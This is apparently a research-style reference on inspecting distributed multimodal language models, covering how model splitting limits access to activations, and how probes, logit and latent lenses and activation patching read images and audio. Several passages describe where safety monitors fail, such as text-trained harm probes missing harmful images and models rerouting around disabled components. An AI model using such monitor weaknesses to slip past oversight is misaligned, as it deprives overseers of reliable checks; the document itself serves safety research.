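# Interpretability and safety of distributed multimodal language models

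## What a distributed multimodal model is and what an inspector can reach

A multimodal language model is a neural network that reads and writes text and also takes in at least one other modality, such as images, sound or video. A distributed model has its weights, computation or training spread over several machines, sites or parties. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Most large commercial models in use today are both multimodal and distributed.

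Interpretability is the study of which numbers inside such a network represent which properties, and which of them the output depends on. Safety researchers want to know this because testing a model's replies covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. An inspector here means anyone who examines a model for safety, from inside or outside the company that runs it. Inspectors may fail because the relevant numbers are on a machine, in a country or with a firm they can't access. They may also have every number and still not know what any of them represents. Distribution mostly makes the numbers harder to access, and extra modalities mostly make them harder to understand.

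### One image on its way through a model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps,

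new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. Activations are all the numbers the model computes along the way for a particular input. They are lost after use unless someone saves them, whereas weights can be stored on disk and inspected later.

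*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma-3-4B, a small model that Google has released openly, processes an image. The software first resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels. An encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors, then divides it into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The model condenses these 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens, the vectors that represent the image from here on. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it does this by taking a plain average over neighbouring patches, so each visual token combines sixteen patches and covers a square of 56 pixels a side. One matrix multiplication changes the length of each token to 2,560 numbers, the width of the language model. The visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and all of them pass through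 the same 34 layers.

An inspector who saved the residual stream for the picture alone would have 256 × 2,560 = 655,360 numbers after each layer, and about 22 million across all layers. These numbers are easy to obtain here because anyone can download the weights, but they are harder to interpret. The inspector can match a text token to an entry in a fixed vocabulary and see which word went in, but visual tokens have no such entries. Yang and colleagues, who worked with a complete, undistributed model, could interpret features on text tokens directly but found those on image tokens opaque, and had to go back to the encoder's attention patterns to see which part of the picture was involved.

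The averaging step also affects access, because sixteen patch vectors cannot be recovered from their mean. The encoder therefore contains detail that never reaches the language model. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) inspects Gemma 3's encoder separately, where there are still 4,096 vectors per image. It trains sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a small number of more readable features, at about half and three quarters of the encoder's depth. Such findings should carry over to other models in the family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the 4B, 12B and 27B versions share one encoder of 417 million parameters (weights), which was frozen while the language models trained. Google computed the image vectors beforehand and trained on the stored results, so the encoder and the language model ran at different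 times during training.

Sound can enter in much the same way. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that in the two smallest models of the next generation, an audio encoder of 305 million parameters processes the recording in chunks of 40 milliseconds and passes continuous vectors to the language model. The 12B version has no encoders. It projects the 640 raw samples in each 40 milliseconds of sound directly into the language model, and does the same with image patches of 48 by 48 pixels, using a single matrix of 35 million parameters. An inspector therefore has no partly processed image to examine between the pixels and the language model, and whatever recognises a face or a road sign must do so in the layers that also handle text. Removing the encoders also removes the most convenient point at which two companies could divide the model between them.

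Models commonly take in video as a series of still frames. *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Amini, Mia and colleagues, 2025) sketches a federated design in which one encoder handles both images and video, a speech-recognition network handles sound, and another module maps their outputs into a common space.

Some models also produce images. One design attaches a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Another uses a single network both to understand images and to generate them. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) left this second design out of *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* because they knew of no studies of its internal mechanisms. Such studies may have appeared since early 2025, but most of what researchers know about how multimodal language models work internally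 is still about models that take in images and answer in text.

### How engineers divide a model

Gemma-3-4B takes up 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on one ordinary graphics card and researchers can study it without splitting it. Google DeepMind nonetheless trained it on 2,048 chips. Larger models need many chips just to run. Engineers can split the work across chips in several ways, and the method they choose affects what an inspector finds on any one machine.

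In *data parallelism*, every machine or group of machines has a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. During training, the copies regularly pool their results, for instance by averaging the corrections each has computed for the weights. In a running service, different users' requests go to different copies. An inspector with access to one copy can examine every layer, but only for the inputs sent to that copy.

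*Tensor parallelism* cuts through the layers themselves. Take an MLP block, which in simplified form computes W₂ f(W₁x). The matrix W₁ turns the incoming vector x into values for several thousand neurons, f is a simple non-linear function, and W₂ turns the neurons' values back into a vector for the residual stream. Engineers can give half of the neurons to machine A and half to machine B, each with its own slices of both matrices:

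MLP(x) = W₂ᴬ f(W₁ᴬx) + W₂ᴮ f(W₁ᴮx).

The two machines compute independently until the final addition. Suppose that at one position in the output vector, machine A contributes 3 and machine B contributes −2, so the model uses the value 1. An inspector with access only to A sees 3. If the inspector uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, and the probe raises an alarm at any value above 2, it will raise a false alarm. If B had contributed −5, the model would use −2, and the value the inspector sees would also have the wrong sign.

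In the usual implementation, the machines immediately add their shares and each receives the total. The correct value is therefore on A a moment later, and an inspector who knows the software can wait for it. But B's half of the neurons never appears on A, so a method that needs every neuron in the layer has to collect them from both machines, which takes extra time and memory.

*Pipeline parallelism* splits a model between layers. One machine might run layers 1 to 17 of Gemma-3-4B and another layers 18 to 34. The first machine sends the second the complete residual stream, so the second has full values rather than partial sums, but it lacks everything computed earlier. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of split for privacy in a text-only system. The user's computer runs the first two and last two layers of a 32-layer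 model, along with the tables that convert words to vectors and back, while a cloud server runs the 28 layers in between. The paper claims that the server cannot tell which tokens the activations came from. This seems too strong for Mistral 7B, one of the two models it uses, because the missing tables are public and a cloud operator could download them and test guesses. The claim is more plausible for a private model. In either case, an inspector in the cloud would have access to 28 of the 32 layers but would not be given the question or the answer.

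*Expert parallelism* applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks ("experts") and a small router picks a few for each token. Gemma 4 has one such version, with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. When engineers place the experts on different machines, each token goes to the machines that hold its experts. Two neighbouring visual tokens from one photograph may go to different machines at one layer and to the same machine at the next. An inspector at a single expert's machine gets complete activations for an arbitrary-looking selection of tokens.

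Real systems combine these methods and add others. For Gemma-3-4B, Google DeepMind lists 16 shards by data, 16 by sequence and 8 replicas, for a total of 2,048 chips. A shard is the part that one machine holds, and sharding by sequence normally means that a single long input is split across several chips. The optimiser state, which is the extra data that training stores for each weight, was also sharded.

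### Machines, sites and parties

All of this can happen inside one building, but "distributed" also covers very different cases. It helps to ask whether a model crosses a boundary between machines, sites, or parties.

Every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is spread across more than one machine. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that "distributed training" in its older technical sense, training on several GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), therefore no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. Even a single-site model uses more than one chip, so an inspector invited to its data centre still faces the 3 and the −2.

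Kryś and colleagues propose reserving "distributed training" for runs across physically distant pools of computers under a central coordinator. This report uses "multi-site training" for such runs, because "distributed" has a broader meaning here. They call training decentralised when it runs on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They place examples in a grid by the number of parties and the number of places. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 alone in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone across several places, but nobody has published how far apart they were. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet, involved many parties in many places. The remaining box, for several parties pooling their machines in one place, contains only a question mark.

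In this reference, "decentralised" training includes runs with a weak coordinator. Kryś and colleagues use INTELLECT-1 as their example of decentralised training, but they also write that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. Some runs send all updates through a single server, and others have an organisation that directs and monitors each GPU. Whether a run has a coordinator matters to an inspector, because even a weak coordinator is someone to ask. Kryś and colleagues also draw consequences for government oversight, but those depend on how real runs behave.

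Distance also means that several versions of the model can exist during training. Because long-distance links are slow, newer algorithms let the copies in a data-parallel run synchronise up to 500 times less often. INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes. The copies' weights diverge between synchronisations, so an inspector who takes the weights from one copy gets only one of these versions.

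Federated learning fits neither of the two categories well, because it has many parties and a firm centre. Each party, or client, keeps its own data. As Amini and colleagues set out the procedure, a server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it further on local data, and the server combines the returned models into a new one and starts again. In the standard version client k, with n_k of the n examples in total, gets the weight P_k = n_k/n, and the whole system looks for the parameters w that minimise

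f(w) = Σ P_k F_k(w),

where F_k is the average error on client k's data. Say a hospital with 900 scans returns the value 0.2 for some parameter and a clinic with 100 scans returns 0.7. The new value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. This looks like the sum across machines A and B, but the situation is nearly the reverse. Each client usually has the entire model and can read every activation for its own inputs. What nobody has is all the data that shaped it. If the clients also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, the server cannot even tell which client pushed a parameter which way.

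A working multimodal model can also be split between parties, most naturally between the encoder and the language model. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) puts the encoder of a small vision-language model on a drone and the language model in the cloud. It splits the model after the projection step because the drone then sends about 21 times less data, with 64 vectors of 576 numbers for each image tile instead of 1,024 vectors of 768. Whether this splits the model between parties or only between machines depends on who runs the cloud.

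*SAGE* (2026) splits the model between two devices so that the one running the language model need not be trusted with private images. A pair of smart glasses runs the encoder, alters the visual tokens to protect privacy, and compresses them before sending them to the other device. Raw images and unprotected tokens stay on the glasses, so an inspector on the receiving device cannot see them any more than a snooping operator can. If the model describes a scene wrongly, the inspector cannot check the original image and may be unable to tell whether the error came from the language model or from the encoder or privacy step.

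### Whether anyone has studied both difficulties together

The surveys contain very little about how to interpret the internals of a distributed multimodal model. Amini and colleagues sort about a hundred papers under six headings: distributed training, distributed inference, computing infrastructure, federated learning and fine-tuning, edge computing, and communication efficiency. Interpretability is not one of these headings, but it appears in their list of future directions, under "Explainability and Transparency". There they discuss vision-language models in general, attribute the opacity to the mixing of visual and textual data, and do not mention that the model might be distributed.

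Lin and colleagues classify interpretability research by model family, technique and application, but not by where the model runs. This is understandable, because researchers mostly study open models small enough to hold in full, and for those the question does not arise. But it means that the literatures on interpretability and distributed models have developed with hardly any contact, and a method that works in one is not guaranteed to work in the other.

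A few papers come close to studying the interpretability of distributed multimodal models. *Bringing Multi-Modal Multi-Task Federated Foundation Models to Education Domain* (2025) states the problem well but offers no experiments. It argues that a federated model's behaviour comes from many clients with different data, so a tool applied to the global model may miss what is peculiar to one client or give an explanation that misleads when applied to all. *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains a multimodal language model federatedly, but reports benchmark scores, which are evidence only about the model's outputs.

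*FedAFD* (2026), a paper on multimodal federated learning, has a section headed "Interpretability Analysis" that plots the vectors produced when 128 samples pass through the encoders of an image client, a text client, a client with both modalities and the central server. The vectors for the same sample lay far apart with separate training but formed a compact cluster with the paper's method. This alignment between parties would matter to anyone hoping to use one probe for all of them, but an inspector could not learn from it what any direction in the space represents.

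*Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) comes closest to an interpretable distributed multimodal language model. A concept-based model first predicts human-named properties and then derives its answer from them, so part of its reasoning is readable by design. The paper extends this approach to clients that hold different modalities. Each modality has its own encoder, and all modalities share the later modules. The paper tests this on the medical dataset CheXpert Plus and calls it a first proof of concept. The system is not presented as a language model, and its readability depends on training with labelled concepts, which nobody has for the open-ended knowledge of models such as Gemma or GPT.

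We know of no study that splits a multimodal language model between parties and tests whether an inspector can still work out what its activations represent. One may exist, since the relevant papers are scattered across several fields. For now, any conclusion about such a model has to combine evidence from split text models with evidence from whole multimodal ones, and assume that those findings hold for a model that is both split and multimodal.

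### Who can obtain what

An outside inspector starts with the outputs that any user gets and whatever the operators have published. For anything else, the inspector depends on the people named in the table, which covers typical cases where the parties have made no further agreement. In the table, "training record" means the data, the order in which the model processed it, the intermediate versions of the weights and the logs.

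| Arrangement | Outputs | Activations | Weights | Training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | The operator; users, for their own requests | The operator, after collecting the shards from its machines | The operator | The operator |
| Several sites under one operator | The operator; users, for their own requests | The operator, from one site if that site has a full copy, otherwise from all of them | The operator | The operator, with logs from every site |
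| Encoder and language model run by different parties | The language model's operator and the user; the encoder's operator only if replies pass back through it | Each party for its own half; both for the visual tokens that cross over | Each party for its own half | Each party for its own half |
| Federated learning | The server and any client, by running the shared model | The server and any client, each on inputs it has | The server and usually every client | The server for the updates, unless secure aggregation hides them; each client for its own data; nobody for the whole |
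| Decentralised training | Anyone with a full copy; if the layers are split, whoever runs the last ones | Anyone with a full copy; otherwise each contributor for the layers it runs | Each contributor for its copy or its part | Each contributor for its own share; a coordinator, if there is one, for the logs it keeps |

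## Reading internal activations with probes and lenses

Probes and lenses are the usual tools for working out what activations represent. They turn a vector from inside the model into something a person can read, such as a harmfulness score or a list of words. The studies in this section all use undivided models, so their results are about understanding activations, not getting access to them. Most of the evidence is also correlational, so a reading may go together with a property of the input even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that property.

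### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe computes one score from an activation vector h:

score = w·h + c.

The inspector collects inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activation h for each, and fits the weights w and the constant c so that harmful requests score higher. This assumes that the property varies along a single direction in activation space, that the labels are right, and that later inputs resemble the training examples.

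Probes can work well on text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks for probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The paper concludes that the information is "linearly separable", but its scores don't establish this because its probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on this model's 4,096-number vectors would have 4,097.

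The logit lens needs no labels. A language model ends by normalising the last residual stream vector and multiplying it by a matrix with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step early:

z = W·LN(h) + b.

Here h is the residual stream at some intermediate layer, LN is the model's final normalisation, W is the output matrix, and b is a constant vector that many models omit. The result z contains a score for every vocabulary entry, and the inspector reads off the highest ones. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) points out that this is a kind of unsupervised linear probing, because W replaces weights that would otherwise have to be fitted. The method assumes that intermediate layers represent concepts in the same coordinates as the last layer. It also needs W and LN, which are normally on the last machine when a model's layers are divided among several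 machines.

### Why the logit lens misreads image patches

W is trained to predict the next token, so near the end of the model, the vector at a text position tends to represent the word that should come next, which may have little to do with the word at that position. Someone inspecting an image patch, however, wants to know what is in the patch.

Krojer and colleagues show the difference on an image that contains written words. At one visual token, their own method returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". "Potato" is a sensible continuation of "couch", but someone who took it as a description would conclude that the model had misread the picture. On patches without writing, the logit lens often returned fragments of words, punctuation or unrelated Chinese tokens. This is less surprising given that the researchers computed the training error only from the caption and never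 scored the output at image positions.

The Tuned Lens refines this method by learning a small correction for each layer before applying W. Krojer and colleagues trained one for each of four models on about 1.15 million visual tokens. It raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in the other three, in one case from 34.3% to 25.2%. The corrections are fitted to reproduce the model's final output, so a better fit may only make the lens better at predicting the next word.

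### LatentLens

LatentLens replaces the output matrix with a library of text activations. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of human-written descriptions of photograph regions, through the language model without any images. They saved the activation of each token at eight layers, keeping at most 20 contexts per vocabulary entry. For example, one saved vector might come from the word "clocks" in a phrase about a stone tower. The library took about 13 hours to build for each language model and fills 26 gigabytes.

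To read a patch, they run the image through the whole model, take the visual token's vector h at the layer of interest, and compare it with every saved vector r by cosine similarity:

cos(h, r) = h·r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖).

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and ignores their lengths. This is useful here because visual token vectors were often ten to a hundred times as long as text token vectors. The reading consists of the five closest matches from any of the eight layers, each with the phrase it was taken from.

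The researchers tested 15 models. They built nine by pairing three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B) with three image encoders, training only the small network that connects the two. The other six were existing vision-language models. For randomly chosen patches, GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words was related to the image. By this measure, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, averaged over models and layers, compared with 24% with the logit lens and 32% with EmbeddingLens, which compares visual tokens with the vectors that words have on entering the model. The researchers checked 1,020 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 in 84.4% of them.

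The logit lens did worst in the early layers, where it made fewer than a quarter of tokens interpretable in all nine purpose-built models. By layers 24 and 30, it made 60% to 80% interpretable in the OLMo-based models. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model already resemble text activations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This plausibly explains the poor early results, because the two older lenses compare visual tokens with input words or output predictions, which they don't resemble.

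The 68% should not be taken too literally, because the test counts a word if it names something elsewhere in the picture or a loosely related idea. In one experiment, the researchers trained the connecting network only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. About 38% of visual tokens still counted as interpretable, although the matches were a few generic words such as "background" and "outside". The existing models Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored only 33% to 35% on average, so the abstract's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model studied is not true of these two. Generic words might account for much of a score that low. When the researchers retrained one connecting network from a different random start, only about half of the top five matching words stayed the same.

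### Why the question leaves the image's vectors unchanged

Most language models use causal masking, so attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. Suppose an image fills positions 1 to 256 and a question starts at position 257. Every layer computes the vectors at the image positions from those positions alone, so the activations there are the same whether the question is "What colour is this car?" or "How do I steal this car?"

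If an image comes before the question and the model does not let image positions attend to later text, the activations at the visual tokens do not depend on the question. An inspector can then read the image once and reuse the result for any question that follows. But an inspector cannot detect harm that arises from combining a harmless picture with a harmless-looking question by reading these tokens, and has to read a later position, such as the last token of the prompt.

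### Visual evidence that the model has but does not use

A model that calls a red traffic light green may never have represented the colour, or may have represented it but not used it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in roughly 6,000 photographs, and listed the possible answers in the question.

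Their probe, VELens, uses the logit lens to compare the correct answer's rank with those of its rivals, rather than relying on the top word. It does this at each visual token inside the object's outline. Say a car is yellow, and at one visual token the lens ranks "yellow" 120th in the vocabulary, "red" 80th, "blue" 300th and "green" 500th. Yellow ranks above two of its three rivals, so the score is 0.67, even though none of these words is in the top ten. VELens averages the scores over the object's tokens at each layer, and a logistic regression turns the averages from all layers into a decision. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Its best version used attention from the question's words to the object's part of the image.

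The best combination had an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Colour and material were easier to decode than shape, perhaps because a small patch can show that a table is red or wooden but not that it is round.

The probe found the necessary evidence for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. LLaVA answered about 39% of the questions wrongly, so the evidence was present but unused in roughly a third of all its answers.

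An imperfect probe can get such a share wrong, and Veikherman and colleagues therefore derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and u the share in which the probe finds nothing. The probe finds nothing either because it misses evidence that is there, at some rate a, or because it correctly reports that there is none, at some rate q:

u = aμ + q(1 − μ) ≥ q(1 − μ).

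Nobody can observe q directly. The researchers added noise to the object in each picture, enough to weaken the evidence while leaving the object recognisable, and measured the share u₋ in which the probe then found nothing. If q is at least as large as u₋, it follows that

μ ≥ 1 − u/u₋.

For LLaVA, u is 15.6%. The published lower bound would follow from a u₋ of about 69%, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is about 77.5%. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%. The upper bound comes from blurring everything except the object. This raised detection by only about two percentage points in LLaVA, so the bound rules out very little.

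The assumption about q is the weak point. If a model represents a banana but not its colour, "yellow" might still rank highly because the words "banana" and "yellow" often appear together in text, and the probe would falsely detect the colour. Noise obscures the banana as well as its colour, so it could remove this false detection and make u₋ larger than q. If that happened often, the true share could be below the published minimum.

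A further experiment gives some support to the diagnosis. The researchers increased the attention that text tokens paid to the object's part of the image, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. The difference is in the expected direction, but about three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained. The method also requires someone to outline the object first, and it made nearly 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

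### The modality gap

VELens used training examples from images. For safety, inspectors would like to train a probe on text, where labelled harmful requests are plentiful, and also use it on images and sound. This may not work because of the modality gap, the systematic difference in position between vectors that have the same meaning but come from different modalities.

Let Δ be the average image vector minus the average text vector, for images and text with the same meaning. Moving from text to images changes the score of a linear probe with weights w by w·Δ on average. Suppose a probe flags anything above 0.5, harmful text scores 0.9, and harmless text scores 0.1. If w·Δ is −0.6, harmful images score 0.3 and harmless ones score −0.5. The probe misses every harmful image, even though it still ranks them above the harmless ones.

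In this example, a few labelled images would be enough to repair the probe by moving the threshold to −0.1. If the gap were at right angles to w, the scores wouldn't change, however large it was. But if the model represents harm along a different direction in images than in text, harmful and harmless images may get the same scores, and no threshold will separate them. An inspector therefore needs to know the gap's direction relative to the probe as well as its size.

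A probe's threshold can fail to carry over even from one text dataset to another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes on four text-only models used a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the XSTest dataset. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another dataset, OR-Bench, because these prompts received lower scores. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. When a probe fails on images, the change in modality therefore may not be the only cause.

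Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation Revision*, tested whether probes trained on text also work on requests with images. They trained a probe on each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) to separate safe from unsafe text requests. About 85% of the probes were more than 80% accurate on a second set of text requests, but nearly all did no better than guessing on requests with images. The results were similar when they swapped the two text sets, even though one contained requests from SafeBench, which also supplied half of the image set.

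This is fairly strong evidence against using a text-trained probe on images without checking it, but it doesn't show why the probes failed. Li and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed cut-off, which can't distinguish a shift in the probe's scores from a change in the relevant direction. Their probes were also small neural networks with two hidden layers, which may transfer differently from linear probes. Half of the image set consists of harmful SafeBench requests, and the other half comes from two parts of the VLGuard dataset that pair safe images with unsafe requests or ask about unsafe images. It is unclear which of these examples, if any, counted as safe. If none did, an accuracy of 50% would mean that the probes missed half of the harmful requests, and the test could not have measured false alarms.

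*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports a similar failure using another method. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless inputs are at each layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and finds that the layers that separate them for text are inactive when the harm is in the image. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), however, changing the text paired with an unsafe image from openly harmful to harmless-sounding clearly changed the activations along a direction linked to refusal, in both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A probe that passes a test on image-and-text requests may therefore be reacting to the text alone, so a fair test needs cases where only the image is harmful.

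The gap also seems to matter for behaviour. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger gap gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts more often, and that the gap appears in pretraining and persists through later fine-tuning. Behavioural tests are needed to determine whether such shifts explain missed refusals.

### Reading models that listen

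*AudioLens* (2025) was an early application of the logit lens to audio language models, and used it to find the layers that resolve properties of a sound. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used the lens to look for words at the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni, mainly in layers 17 to 38 of 48.

In one example from Fan and colleagues, the model received an audio clip followed by a written question about which president had to resign. The model's own transcript of the clip was garbled, yet the lens returned "water" and "gate" at neighbouring audio positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". The researchers describe this as a hidden chain of inference leading to the answer. But causal masking prevents the question from affecting the earlier audio positions, so the words look more like associations with the clip than steps in answering the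 question.

To check that such readings come from the sound, the researchers kept the written question and its four options identical and changed only the audio. They took the option with the best rank at any audio position as the lens's answer, and scored it so that guessing would give 25%. Over 140 clips, the lens's answer was correct 40.0% of the time with the real sound, 32.2% with another clip of the same category, and 21.8% with silence. The mismatched clip is the fairer comparison because silence takes up fewer positions, which gives the options fewer chances to rank well. Accuracy with the real sound was higher than with the mismatched clip by a modest 7.8 percentage points.

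A monitor would face a harder task than this test because it would not have four options to choose from. With the real sound, the correct answer's median rank was 2,297th out of 152,064 vocabulary entries. That rank is better than chance, but someone scanning the top few words for an unknown danger would usually miss the correct one. A monitor would also have to read many positions, because in the clips where Fan and colleagues measured this, only 4% to 30% of audio positions carried the relevant concept in the middle layers.

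The audio activations contain information that a written description loses. Across 1,000 clips, the model's accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher when it answered questions from the sound than when it answered from its own caption. In one case it recognised a lion's roar from the sound, but answered "wolf" when it had only the caption. Someone who monitors only transcripts would therefore miss some of the information the model uses.

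The position of the reading in the sequence also determines what it can reveal. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the logit lens only to the last position and checked whether the top three words included the model's final choice. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they included it in 40% of cases in the middle layers, approaching 100% after layer 21. This shows at which layers the next word becomes predictable, but not what information the model took from the audio.

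Fan and colleagues did not train a safety probe on text and then test it on speech, so their results don't show whether such a probe would fail on speech the way Li and colleagues' probes failed on images.

### What a successful reading does not prove

A probe can succeed by detecting something other than the property it is named for. The study of text probes on XSTest and OR-Bench checked for this with a classifier that used only the words of each prompt and none of the model's activations. It reached an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, against at least 0.88 for the probes, so the activations contained information that simple word counts missed. Yet the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, so they seem to respond largely to how harmful a prompt sounds. For images, the corresponding check would be a classifier that uses only the text, or only simple features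 of the picture such as its colours.

A correct reading also does not show that the information matters to the task. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attached irrelevant images to questions and trained probes on the visual tokens as they entered the language model. In all 13 models tested, the probes identified the irrelevant image's category 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing among the 20 categories. A probe for dangerous objects could likewise flag a knife in the background when the user is asking about the weather.

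A model's activations may contain relevant information that has no effect on its answer. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the words LatentLens finds influence what a model does. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Activation patching, for example, copies activations from one run into another.

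## Changing internal activations and tracing circuits

The simplest causal test of a multimodal model is to keep the question, swap the image and see whether the answer changes. This requires no access to the model's activations. If the model answers "red" for a red square and "blue" for a blue one, the image determined the answer, but if it answers "red" both times, it may be guessing from the text. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) also removed the image altogether, and Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at naming objects in photographs fell from 97.9% to 9.6%.

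Swapping the image shows that the model uses it, but an inspector has to change the activations themselves to find out which ones carry the information. As with the probes and lenses, the studies used complete models rather than models split between parties.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the inspector runs the model on two inputs and saves the activations. The inspector then reruns the first input, replacing the activations at a chosen layer and set of positions with those from the second input. The model computes the later layers as usual.

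Let x be the original input, x′ the same question with a different image, and y′ the correct answer for x′. Salazar and colleagues measure the effect as

score = [P(y′ | x, patched) − P(y′ | x)] / [P(y′ | x′) − P(y′ | x)].

Suppose the original image shows a red square and the other shows a blue one. The model gives "blue" a probability of 0.05 for the red square and 0.85 for the blue square. Copying the layer 20 activations at the image positions from the blue run into the red run raises the probability of "blue" to 0.65. The score is (0.65 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.75, so the copied activations closed three quarters of the gap in probability between the two runs. Scores for different parts of the model need not add up to 1, because the same information can be in several places.

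Patching every image position before the first layer is the same as swapping the image, so the score there has to be 1. The depth at which the score falls shows where later positions have already received the image information needed for the answer. The words are identical in both runs, so if patching the text positions changes the answer, those positions must contain information from the image.

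The choice of the second input also matters. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This doesn't require a matching second picture, but the noisy input is unlike the model's training data, so the model's components may behave unusually. Results are easier to interpret with a matched pair, such as a red square and a blue square that differ only in colour. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), which patches image and text positions separately in PaliGemma-3B, measures the shift in the whole next-token distribution, so it doesn't require choosing an alternative answer beforehand.

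Patching one position at a time is slow. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies patching to models that control robots, points out that every position in every layer needs another full pass through the model. For Gemma-3-4B, with 256 visual tokens and 34 layers, that would take 8,704 passes for one pair of images. Researchers therefore usually patch groups of positions or estimate the effects from gradients.

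*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows why patching can reveal what a probe might miss. It studies a vision transformer, a network that processes only images, trained to count objects. One image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. When the researchers copied the middle-layer activations at A's location from the one-object image into the run on the two-object image, the model's count changed from 2 to 1. Object A was the same in both images, so the activations at its location must have carried information about the rest of the scene as well as A, and the model used that information to count.

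### The route from image to answer

Salazar and colleagues used patching in Qwen3-VL-4B to find out how visual information reaches the last position, where the model produces its answer. They found two routes. When the model named an object, the information moved directly from the image positions to the last position, and patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, such as whether one object is left of another, the information first moved to the question's tokens in the middle layers. After that, patching the image positions no longer changed the answer.

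They also put the two routes in conflict by giving the question's tokens activations from one picture while the image positions held activations from another. On photographs, the answer matched the picture supplied at the question's tokens in 91.4% of cases for spatial relations but in only 3.3% for naming objects. For locating a single object, it matched that picture in 89.9% of cases with photographs but in none with simple coloured shapes. When the prompt listed the allowed answers, naming an object also relied partly on the question's tokens. A monitor that reads only one group of positions could therefore work under one prompt format and fail under another.

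When the researchers blocked the direct route, the model switched to the other one and still performed the task. So if disabling a component doesn't reduce accuracy, that doesn't show that the model normally ignores the component. Switching routes could also be a problem for safety. A developer who disables the route by which a model recognises weapons, for example, might find that it still recognises them by another route.

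Researchers who study text models often patch activations only at the last position. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this method on vision-language models with pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They copied activations from a run on a normal yellow banana and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". In nine models, with 100 examples each, patching the last position changed the answer in 0–1% of cases, while patching every position changed it in 60–84%. They conclude that last-position patching is poorly suited to vision-language models because visual information is spread over many image tokens.

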